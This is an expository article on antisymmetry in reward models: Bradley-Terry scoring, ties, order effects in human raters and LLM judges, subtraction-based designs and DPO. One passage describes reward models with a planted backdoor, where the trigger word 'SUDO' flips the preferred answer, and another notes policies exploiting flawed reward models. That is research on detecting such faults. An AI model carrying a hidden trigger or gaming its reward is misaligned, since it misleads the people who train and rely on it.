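# Antisymmetry in reward models: why swapping two responses must reverse the preference, and which models guarantee it

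## Preference labels, reward models and models that compare pairs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Companies that build chat assistants train reward models on comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better one. Antisymmetry is the property that the model's prediction reverses when the two responses change places. If the model gives response a a 75% chance of beating response b, it must give b a 25% chance of beating a, whichever response comes first in the input. Some widely used models break this requirement. Whether a model can break it depends mostly on how it receives the two responses as input.

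Researchers began using comparisons because nobody knows how to write down a rule for what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error using a numerical reward, which a designer usually has to specify in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the alternative to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from people's judgments that one piece of behavior was better than another. Researchers first applied the idea at scale to simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2019 they had applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

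### How a comparison is collected and used

Each record of preference data contains a prompt, two responses and a label for which response is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets the label to 1 if the annotator preferred response 1 and −1 otherwise. The numbering of the two responses is arbitrary.

Annotators often give more detail than that. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that has no tie option because its number of steps is even. Developers commonly discard the extra detail and keep only the winner. The label then records only that one response is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

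For its InstructGPT project, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses give 36 pairs with a known winner. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so a single label is weak evidence, and a sensible model predicts a probability instead of a fixed winner.

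Lambert notes that many teams take their preference labels from another AI model because human data is expensive, and that the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. Some models that compare pairs therefore produce preference data as well as learn from it.

Some developers adjust a language model directly on these labels, but the older and still common method is to train a reward model first. Kaufmann and colleagues give practical reasons for this extra step: predicting labels is an ordinary supervised-learning problem, engineers can test the reward model by itself, and once it works it can score any number of responses that no human has looked at. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on contractors' rankings for 33,000 prompts, then ran the next stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

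That next stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy optimized too hard against an imperfect reward model learns to produce responses that the model mistakenly scores highly. Their contractors preferred the outputs of a policy trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

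A reward model can also improve responses without further training. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N candidate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *BiasReducer* (2026), a study of how to correct faulty reward models, tests its corrections in both uses. An error in the reward model matters in both because its scores determine which response is preferred.

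### Two designs

A scalar reward model takes one prompt and one response and returns a single number. Engineers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions. As *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, they replace its last layer, which scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number, and then train the model on comparisons. To compare two responses, they run the model on each and prefer the one with the higher score. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated judges, evaluates reward models this way. Each run includes only one of the responses, so neither comes first.

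A pair model reads the prompt and both responses together, with one response placed first and the other second, and predicts which is better. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build one. The first, PairRM, is a trained classifier. It joins the prompt, the first response and the second response into a single text with separators between them, and an added output layer predicts the preference from the model's state at the final token. The second method instructs a language model to act as an expert rater of summaries, shows it "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", and asks it to output 1 or 2. Training then uses the model's raw score for one of those tokens as the measure of preference.

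A capable language model can do the same job with no special training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models a question and two answers, and asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Researchers call a model used this way a large language model (LLM) judge, and many benchmarks of chat assistants now rely on one.

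NVIDIA used a trained pair model of this kind in its Nemotron series. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model receives the conversation and two candidate responses, writes an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (response 1 is far superior) to 6 (response 2 is far superior). Because the model has read both responses before it writes either helpfulness score, it is not a scalar reward model, even though it scores each response separately.

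The literature tends to use a different division from the one between scalar and pair models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates discriminative models, which have an output layer for a score, from generative models, which use the language model's ability to predict text. Either type can read one response or two. PairRM is discriminative and reads two, while a language model that grades a single answer from 1 to 10, which Zheng and colleagues also tried, is generative and reads one. The effect of order depends on whether both responses are in the same input.

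Pair models take more compute to run. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 runs of a scalar reward model, while comparing every pair among them takes 120 runs of a pair model, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders. NVIDIA's engineers avoided most of these runs by arranging the 16 responses in a circle and comparing each only with the next, which takes 16 runs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) kept a pair model and built it on a larger base. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) dropped the circle and used the pair model to compare every response from the policy with one fixed response written by a different model, Gemma 4 31B-it.

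Developers accept this drawback because they think pair models judge better, and there is decent evidence that they do. *RRC* (2026) trained a discriminative and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The generative model was significantly better at ranking responses. However, when its probabilities were used as scores in policy training, the gain over the discriminative model was marginal. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the generative model's training, which taught it to compare responses, and its use in policy training, which required scores. NVIDIA used generative reward models because they are harder for policies to exploit than scalar ones, although *Nemotron 3 Ultra* acknowledges that substantial failures remain.

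### From scores to probabilities

Whichever design a developer chooses, the aim is to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The arithmetic is easier with log-odds. If the probability p that an annotator prefers a to b is 0.75, the odds are p/(1 − p) = 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. Log-odds are positive when a is more likely to be preferred, negative when b is, and zero when both are equally likely. They can be any real number, which suits a neural network because its raw output is also unbounded.

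The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability:

sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The pair score f(a,b) is the log-odds that response a, in the first slot, beats response b, in the second. The logistic function converts this score to a probability, so a score of 1.10 gives a a 0.75 probability of winning. A pair model that outputs a probability has a pair score even if its builders never compute it.

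A scalar reward model produces one number per response, written r(a) and r(b), and needs a rule for turning two such numbers into a probability. Almost all of them use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

If r(a) is 2.3 and r(b) is 1.2, the difference is 1.1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.75 that a wins. The difference in scores is the log-odds that a wins. Swapping a and b changes only the sign of that difference, so the formula is antisymmetric whatever the scores are. The scores have no meaning on their own, since 102.3 and 101.2 would give the same 0.75. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by contractors averaged 0.

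Training fits the scores to the labels by adjusting the network to reduce the average loss. The loss for each comparison is −ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the scores above, a label in favor of a gives a loss of about 0.29. A label in favor of b gives about 1.39, and it pushes the scores together much harder than a label in favor of a pushes them apart.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons, and statisticians have used it to rank sports teams from match results. Researchers adopted it for training language models by treating each response as a team and each label as the result of a match.

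The analogy is loose because a response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. By contrast, Sun and colleagues point out that a public chatbot leaderboard compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. One comparison is too few to score a response reliably by counting wins, so the reward model has to infer the score from the text. This also lets it score responses that nobody has compared.

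Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions about annotators under which the formula holds exactly. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks the response that seems higher. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks a is the sigmoid of the difference in true values. A normal distribution would replace the sigmoid with a different curve, giving an older model known as Thurstone's. In both models, the annotator compares two separately perceived values, and the order in which the annotator saw the responses has no effect.

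### A judge that contradicts itself

A pair model has no such guarantee. For example, Zheng and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 to compare two answers to the question "What are some business etiquette norms when doing business in Japan?" GPT-3.5 had written answer A, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, had written answer B. When A came first, GPT-4 preferred A as the more detailed answer and cited its advice on dress code and language. When the researchers put B first and changed nothing else, GPT-4 preferred B as the more detailed answer and cited its advice on titles and eye contact.

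Each explanation is reasonable on its own, because each answer covers points that the other omits, so a reader who saw only one run would have no reason to suspect a problem. But the two verdicts contradict each other, since one is that A is better than B and the other is that B is better than A. The pair scores f(A,B) and f(B,A) are both positive, while antisymmetry requires them to have opposite signs. Zheng and colleagues had foreseen this problem, and their standard instructions for pairwise comparison told the judge not to let the order of the responses influence its decision.

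Newer models still change some verdicts when the two answers are swapped. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small open models as judges with random sampling switched off. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of them, depending on the judge.

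## What antisymmetry requires and why a preference should satisfy it

The verdicts that changed in that experiment are mistakes only if a preference should not depend on the order of the responses. Papers on reward modeling tend to assume this with little discussion. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines a preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, and assumes it is antisymmetric. Its method relies on this assumption because it treats training as a game between two policies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The assumption is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how people produce labels, and parts of it fail in real datasets.

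### The condition for labels, probabilities and scores

When labels are +1 or −1, a record with response a first, response b second and the label +1 contains the same information as a record with b first, a second and the label −1. For a single label, antisymmetry means that exchanging the responses changes the label's sign. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a straightforward property of the labeling scheme and base much of their theory on it.

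Now let P(a,b) be the probability that the response in the first slot wins when a is in the first slot and b is in the second. If the labels flip whenever the responses change places, a probability of p becomes 1 − p, so

P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1

The pair score f(a,b) is ln[P(a,b)/(1 − P(a,b))], and after the swap it is ln[P(b,a)/(1 − P(b,a))]. Substituting 1 − P(a,b) for P(b,a) turns the original fraction upside down, and the logarithm of an inverted fraction is the negative of the original logarithm. Hence

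f(a,b) = −f(b,a)

The converse also holds, because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z). Other curves have this property. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes a family of "linear" models that pass a difference in merit through a curve H with H(−x) = 1 − H(x). The family includes Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry formula.

When a response a is compared with itself, the condition becomes 2P(a,a) = 1, so P(a,a) must be exactly 1/2 and f(a,a) must be 0. Any pair model can therefore be tested easily, without human labels, by giving it the same text in both slots. Only the slots differ, so any departure from 1/2 is an order effect. A model can pass this test and still violate antisymmetry. For example, if an otherwise antisymmetric model added 0.5 to the first response's log-odds whenever the two texts differed, it would give exactly 1/2 on every self-comparison but violate antisymmetry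 on every other pair.

### The argument from how people choose

The case for antisymmetry needs three premises: a label is about the responses, not the slots they appear in; the rater chooses exactly one response; and the order of display carries no information about quality. Suppose people choose a over b 70% of the time when a comes first. If the label concerns only the responses and the order is uninformative, they should also choose a 70% of the time when a comes second. Since they must choose one response, they choose b the other 30% of the time. So P(a,b) is 0.7 and P(b,a) is 0.3, which add up to 1.

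In some comparisons, the slot is part of what is being compared. White moves first in chess, which is an advantage, so a forecast that ignored who had white would be less accurate. Chat assistants have no equivalent. A user normally receives one response, so a tendency to favor whichever answer came first corresponds to nothing in the product the developer is trying to improve. The premise that labels are about responses is therefore partly a decision about what to measure, and it is easy to defend for reward models.

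Antisymmetry is also a weak premise, because plenty of bad labeling satisfies it. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favors GPT-4's output over GPT-3's, regardless of quality. These labels are unfair to GPT-3, but they are still antisymmetric because the annotator picks GPT-4's output whichever position it is in.

The order of two responses carries no information about which one people prefer if a random draw decides which goes first, as in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. If a researcher always lists the stronger system's answers second, position does predict the winner, and a pair model that learns to favor the second position will predict the labels better. The model would lose this advantage if the answers were reordered.

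The remaining premise is that the rater chooses exactly one response. Bradley's version of the model requires this and so does not permit ties, but real raters often have no preference between two responses.

### Ties

Dataset builders often avoid ties by not offering them as an option. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators six grades of preference and no option for "equally good", to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder at small differences. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs that had received the same helpfulness rating. But for about 22% of all tasks, the annotators' choices averaged out to no preference, and the team dropped those tasks from training.

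Requiring a winner for every pair can also record a preference where there is none. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair from a widely used training set in which two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain much the same facts. GPT-4 had scored both 8.5, but the dataset marks one as preferred and the other as rejected.

If ties are allowed, P(a,b) + P(b,a) equals 1 minus the probability of a tie, rather than 1. Swapping the responses exchanges the probabilities of winning and losing and leaves the probability of a tie unchanged, so antisymmetry now requires P(win) − P(loss) to change sign.

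P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a model with this behavior in 1967. It adds to Bradley-Terry a threshold t, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes as the judge's threshold of sensory perception. A response has to be better by a clear enough margin for the judge to notice:

P(a wins) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b) − t)

P(b wins) = sigmoid(r(b) − r(a) − t)

The remaining probability is that of a tie. With a score difference of 1.1 and a threshold of 0.5, a wins with probability 0.646, b wins with probability 0.168, and they tie with probability 0.186. Swapping them exchanges the first response's win and loss probabilities and leaves the tie probability unchanged, so P(win) − P(loss) goes from 0.478 to −0.478. Counting a tie as half a win, as chess tournaments do, recovers the original form. The first response's expected score is then 0.739 in one order and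 0.261 in the other, which add up to 1.

Allowing ties also changes the corollary about self-comparison. A response compared with itself must still win as often as it loses, but the probability of each can be anything from 0 to 1/2. With a threshold of 0.5, the Rao-Kupper model gives 0.378 for a win, 0.378 for a loss and 0.245 for a tie. These probabilities satisfy antisymmetry but are implausible, since a careful reader shown the same text twice would call it a tie every time.

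The same requirement applies to graded scales. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, analyzed a seven-point scale on which 30 secretaries had compared brands of typewriter ribbon, from strong preference for one brand through no preference to strong preference for the other. He requires the scale to be symmetric, so that a strong preference for h over i becomes an equally strong preference in the opposite direction when the two trade places. His main model reduces to Rao and Kupper's with three points and to Bradley and Terry's with two. Agresti also states that the model assumes the order in which raters compare the items has no effect, an assumption that papers on reward models usually leave unstated.

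Ties, then, require a change of bookkeeping and little else. Order effects in people are a more serious objection.

### When human raters favor a slot

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in effect ran the self-comparison test on people. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked which was best. People chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*. None mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in quality that did not exist.

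Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a poor way to find order effects. In Wu's own experiment with AI text, fifty participants each compared pairs of responses and picked the better one. On some trials, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They noticed the switch in only 9% of 200 such trials. This is evidence about people's memory for their choices, not about order effects, but it suggests that a human rater's fluent justification is about as unreliable as the two GPT-4 gave for its contradictory verdicts on Japanese etiquette.

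Statisticians have had a model for order effects for a long time. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, credits the standard version to Davidson and Beaver (1977), who added a constant to the Bradley-Terry log-odds. With a in the first slot and b in the second, it is

f(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + d

A positive d favors the first slot and a negative d favors the second. Swapping the responses doesn't change d, so the model is antisymmetric only if d is zero.

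Suppose d is 0.4. If a is better than b by 1.1, people choose a 82% of the time when it comes first and 67% of the time when it comes second. The order changes the size of the majority, but a wins either way. If a is better by only 0.2, the majority chooses whichever response comes first, with 65% choosing a when a is first and 55% choosing b when b is first. So counting reversed verdicts understates how often order matters, because it misses every pair in which one response is good enough to win from either slot.

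Any pair score f(a,b) is the sum of an antisymmetric part and a slot part. The antisymmetric part, A(a,b) = [f(a,b) − f(b,a)]/2, changes sign when you swap the responses. The slot part, S(a,b) = [f(a,b) + f(b,a)]/2, stays the same. In Davidson and Beaver's model, the antisymmetric part is r(a) − r(b) and the slot part is d.

The slot part can vary from pair to pair. Glickman analyzed 11,802 decisive games between chess masters and found signs that white's advantage is slightly larger for the strongest pairs, though he calls this result less conclusive than his finding about draws. His model lets the advantage depend on the pair's average strength, which is the same whichever player has white. An order effect in raters could similarly vary with the length of the responses or the difficulty of the prompt, and a single d would then describe it badly.

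### Separating the slot from the quality

Estimating d requires some variation in the order. Suppose answers from system X always come first, answers from system Y always come second, and X wins 60% of the comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. X could be better by 0.41 with no order effect, equally good with d equal to 0.41, or worse by 0.2 with d equal to 0.61. Collecting more labels in the same order can't distinguish these explanations, because the data only reveal the sum of the quality difference and d.

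Showing some of the pairs in the opposite order makes it possible to separate the quality difference from the order effect d. If X wins 60% of the time when first and 50% when second, then in log-odds the quality difference plus d is 0.41, and the quality difference minus d is 0. The quality difference and d are therefore each about 0.2, and without an order effect X would win about 55% of the time.

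*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows the problem in a real dataset. Its annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written a disproportionate share of the second responses, or that the response people read last may have made more of an impression. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings also favored Response 2, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9% for Response 1. These ratings don't settle which explanation is right, because annotators gave them with both responses in front of them, so the order could have influenced the ratings too. If order caused the entire gap, d would be small, roughly −0.13 on the tasks that had a winner, but the published percentages can't show how much of the gap order caused.

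A direct test would show the same people the same pair in both orders. This is difficult because people may remember the pair, or their earlier judgment of it, when it comes back reversed. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating machine translation, measured order effects in language models but decided against measuring them in its human annotators.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of human and model raters on multilingual data, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options flipped and found that humans were over 90% consistent on average. Memory may have raised that figure if the same people saw both versions. Still, this is the best direct evidence in this report on human raters of text, and it suggests that order effects in people can be modest.

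Testing whether order affects people's choices also requires a baseline for how often they change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favored the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If an experimenter swapped the order after three days and a third of the choices changed, they could not attribute the changes to the swap without knowing how many would have occurred without it. Shaik and colleagues did not have this problem with their model judges, whose verdicts never varied when the order stayed the same.

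### Why a reward model should ignore the order effect

If human choices depend on order, a model used to forecast the next label from a particular annotation website should include d, because d would improve the forecast.

A reward model should instead estimate which response people would rather have. In Davidson and Beaver's model, that preference is r(a) − r(b), and d is a nuisance term that the analyst estimates in order to remove. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They consider it defensible to train on a weak preference, such as when an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time. But they think the model should not learn variation that depends on surface wording or presentation order.

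Their larger complaint is that many labels express no preference, because people asked for an opinion will give one to be cooperative. This is a problem for reward modeling, but it only sometimes violates antisymmetry. A rater with no opinion who picks at random chooses each response half the time in either order, which satisfies the condition exactly, while one who always clicks the first option violates it as badly as possible. Checking for order effects will therefore detect only the rater who always clicks the first option.

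The usual precaution is to randomize the order, so that a slot's influence favors each system equally often and tends to cancel over many comparisons. The slot can still influence any individual label. *LLMAdBench* used random order and repeatedly split its human labels in half to check whether both halves gave the same overall preferences. The reliability was 0.966 or higher, so collective preferences can be very stable even where individual choices are not.

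### What an antisymmetric model can still get wrong

Antisymmetry requires a model's preference between two responses to reverse when their order is swapped, but it does not guarantee that the model prefers the better response.

Preferences are transitive if a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c. Munos and colleagues give an example in which preferences are antisymmetric but not transitive. People fall into three equal groups. One group always prefers b to a, another always prefers a to c, and the third always prefers c to b. Each group is split evenly on the other two pairs. Overall, b beats a, a beats c, and c beats b, each with probability 2/3. Swapping the two responses in any of these pairs changes the probability to 1/3, as antisymmetry requires, but the preferences form a cycle. A score difference cannot represent such a cycle, although other antisymmetric models can.

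A model can also be transitive without being antisymmetric. If a, b and c have scores of 3, 2 and 1 and the model adds an order term of 0.4 to the score difference, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c in either order, so the verdicts are transitive. But f(a,b) is 1.4 and f(b,a) is −0.6 rather than −1.4, so the model is not antisymmetric.

For probabilities, transitivity comes in degrees. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.7 and b beats c with probability 0.6. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, defines weak transitivity as requiring that a beat c with probability at least 0.5, moderate transitivity as requiring at least 0.6, and strong transitivity as requiring at least 0.7. Antisymmetry requires none of these, but Bradley-Terry satisfies the strong version and predicts 0.78 in this case.

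Accuracy is also separate from antisymmetry. If people prefer a to b 75% of the time, a model that puts the chance of preferring a at 25% in one order and the chance of preferring b at 75% in the other is antisymmetric but favors the wrong response both times. Wu produced a less contrived case by training scalar reward models on preference data after swapping the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs, which left nothing to learn. The models' accuracy fell to chance, but they remained antisymmetric because they still compared responses by subtracting scores. Their scores rose with the length of the response, so they were not random.

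Violating antisymmetry can limit a model's accuracy. If swapping two responses changes which one the model prefers on 20% of pairs, one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, assuming that one response really is better. Its accuracy averaged over both orders then cannot exceed 90%. Satisfying antisymmetry does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, because a model can prefer the worse response in both orders.

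A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses win, so that responses given a 75% chance win about 75% of the time. Multiplying every score in a calibrated scalar model by 3 turns a difference of 1.1 into 3.3 and raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.96. The preferred response stays the same in either order, and the model is as antisymmetric and accurate as before, but it is now badly overconfident. Wu's experiments show that accuracy and the size of score differences can be only loosely related. In the smaller of the two reward models, swapping about 16% of the training labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses, while accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped.

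Antisymmetry is probably easiest to confuse with stability under rewording, since both require a verdict to survive a change that should not matter. Suppose a scalar model scores response a at 2.3 and response b at 1.2, so a wins. Someone then rephrases a without changing its meaning, and the new version scores 0.9, so b wins. Each comparison reverses correctly when the responses are swapped, but the two verdicts are inconsistent because the meaning of a did not change.

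*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for such cases. The method measures which words in each response most affect a Bradley-Terry reward model's score, has GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeats until the preference reverses. In one example, a user writes about feeling better when drunk. The reward model at first preferred a reply that suggested deep breathing to one that was glad the user enjoyed drinking. After GPT-4o reworded both replies, the preference reversed. Because the method keeps searching until it finds a reversal, the example shows that harmless rewording can cause one, but not how often everyday rewording does.

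The same study includes reward models with a planted fault. When the prompt asked which US state produces the most peaches, one of them preferred "California" to "Georgia", but it preferred "Georgia" if the prompt also contained the meaningless word "SUDO". Swapping the two answers would not have exposed the fault, because with that word in the prompt the model prefers "Georgia" in either order.

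## How subtracting two scores makes a model antisymmetric

A scalar reward model can prefer the wrong response, but it cannot contradict itself when the responses change places, because it compares them by subtraction. The proof takes one line:

r(b) − r(a) = −[r(a) − r(b)]

The difference between two scores is antisymmetric for any scoring function r, whether the scores come from a good network, a bad one, or a list of random numbers with one fixed entry per response.

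To turn the difference into a probability, the model passes it through a link function F, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If F(z) + F(−z) = 1 for every z, the probabilities for the two orders are consistent:

P(a,b) + P(b,a) = F(r(a) − r(b)) + F(r(b) − r(a)) = 1

Suppose r(a) is 1.2 and r(b) is 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry formula converts it to a 0.69 probability that a wins. Swapping the two responses changes the difference to −0.8, which the curve converts to a 0.31 probability that b wins. Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve instead, which gives 0.79 and 0.21 for the same scores.

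Subtracting the scores makes their difference antisymmetric, but swapping the responses reverses the preference only if the curve F also satisfies F(z) + F(−z) = 1. Some rising curves don't. One example is the complementary log-log link, F(z) = 1 − e^(−e^z), which statisticians sometimes use to model the time until an event. It gives 0.89 for a difference of 0.8 and 0.36 for a difference of −0.8, which add up to 1.25. It also gives the response in the first slot a 0.63 chance of being preferred when the scores are equal.

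A suitable curve follows if annotators treat both responses alike. Sun and colleagues describe annotators as having a bias toward each response. If the two biases are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, so neither response is more likely to get the larger bias. This is true even of a lopsided distribution such as the Gumbel, which gives the logistic curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula similarly, from a model that treats each response's score as uncertain. The symmetry breaks if an annotator's bias tends to be larger for whichever response comes first.

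### One network scores both responses

The usual implementation uses one network to score both responses. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, the network scores the preferred response, then the rejected one, and the program subtracts the scores to compute the Bradley-Terry loss. Since both scores come from the same weights, each update changes the scoring rule for both responses.

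In *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (2019), Köppel, Segner and colleagues proved that a design of this kind is antisymmetric. Their model, DirectRanker, compares two documents, a and b, to decide which is more relevant to a search. Two identical copies of a network each turn one document into a list of numbers. The model subtracts one list from the other and passes the result to a single output neuron, which takes a weighted sum and applies an activation function τ. A weighted sum of differences equals the difference of two weighted sums, so the output is τ(g(a) − g(b)), where g is the weighted sum for one document and serves as its score.

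The proof requires the copies to share all their parameters, the output neuron to add no constant, and τ to satisfy τ(−z) = −τ(z). Köppel and colleagues also require τ to preserve the sign of its input, which makes the model transitive.

An earlier method removed the constants from every neuron and used only activation functions with τ(−z) = −τ(z). It also needed input features that change sign when the documents are swapped, and Köppel and colleagues point out that such features are hard to design without losing information. DirectRanker subtracts only at the end, so the shared network can have any structure, as long as it always gives the same output for the same input. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can violate this requirement if each response gets a different random pattern. Engineers normally turn it off after training.

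Subtracting two scores gives an antisymmetric comparison no matter how the scores were learned. Sun and colleagues also train a classifier that reads one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier can predict that both responses in a pair won, which is impossible, but the difference between its log-odds for the two responses still changes sign when they are swapped.

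### What cancels in the difference

Engineers sometimes add a swapped copy of every comparison to the training data, with the label reversed. This doesn't change the average loss if the model computes its preference by subtracting two scores. If a beat b, the original record's loss is −ln sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)). In the swapped record, b comes first and the label is −1, so the loss is −ln sigmoid(−[r(b) − r(a)]), which is the same number.

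For the same reason, a dataset can list the winner first in every record. A pair model without built-in antisymmetry could fit such data perfectly by always choosing the first response, but a score difference can't represent a preference for a position.

Nishimori and colleagues use this property to simplify the analysis of labeling errors. In one of their simulations, the first item was truly better in 80% of pairs, and those pairs were all labeled correctly. Half the labels on the other 20% were wrong. For a model that subtracts scores, swapping a random half of the pairs, along with their labels, leaves the expected loss unchanged. After the swap, each slot holds the better item half the time, and 10% of labels are wrong whichever slot holds it. So for such a model, errors concentrated in one slot are equivalent to the same number spread evenly over both. Subtraction doesn't correct the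 errors, since 10% of the labels are wrong either way.

Swapped copies do matter for measuring calibration. Suppose a model gives one response in each of 100 pairs a 0.7 chance of winning, and 70 of those responses win. The model is well calibrated. But if every record lists the winner first, the model looks badly calibrated, because the first response always wins while the prediction is 0.7 in 70 records and 0.3 in the other 30. Adding the swapped copies puts 30 losses alongside the 70 wins at 0.7, which gives the correct 70%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, adds swapped copies before measuring calibration for this reason.

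The models in that comparison give each score a range. If r(a) is between 0.9 and 1.5 and r(b) is between 0.2 and 0.6, then r(a) − r(b) is between 0.3 and 1.3. The probability that a wins is therefore between 0.57 and 0.79, and the probability that b wins is between 0.21 and 0.43. Each upper limit is 1 minus the other response's lower limit, so the ranges are antisymmetric too.

Any term that depends only on the prompt also cancels. If r(x,a) is the score of response a to prompt x, adding a number c(x) to the score of every response to x leaves the difference between any two of those scores unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a term. They prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities, and the same best policy when training penalizes drift from a starting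 policy.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine c(x), so a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. One of the training losses in *RewardUQ* constrains c(x) by penalizing the square of r(x,a) + r(x,b), which pushes each pair of scores to center on zero. The sum is the same in either order, so swapping the responses doesn't change the penalty. Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. The score difference then includes c(x) for one prompt minus c(x) for the other, so the labels carry information about c(x).

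### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It still subtracts one response's score from the other's, but it computes both scores from the policy's probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of policy training, which is to maximize the reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. For a reward r, the policy that achieves this is

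π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · e^(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives response a to prompt x, and π_ref(a|x) is the reference policy's probability. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β ln[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The remaining term, β ln[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)], is the implicit reward, and DPO puts the difference between the two implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss.

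For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made response a 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy and response b half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30 and 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.07. The difference is 0.37, so response a wins with probability 0.59 and response b with probability 0.41. The same two policies score each response separately, so the order of the responses does not affect these probabilities.

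This form does not restrict which preferences the method can learn within the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent every reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. However, antisymmetry is guaranteed only for the implicit reward. If someone shows the trained policy two answers in one prompt and asks which is better, the policy acts as a pair model, and its choice may depend on their order.

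### What subtraction assumes beyond antisymmetry

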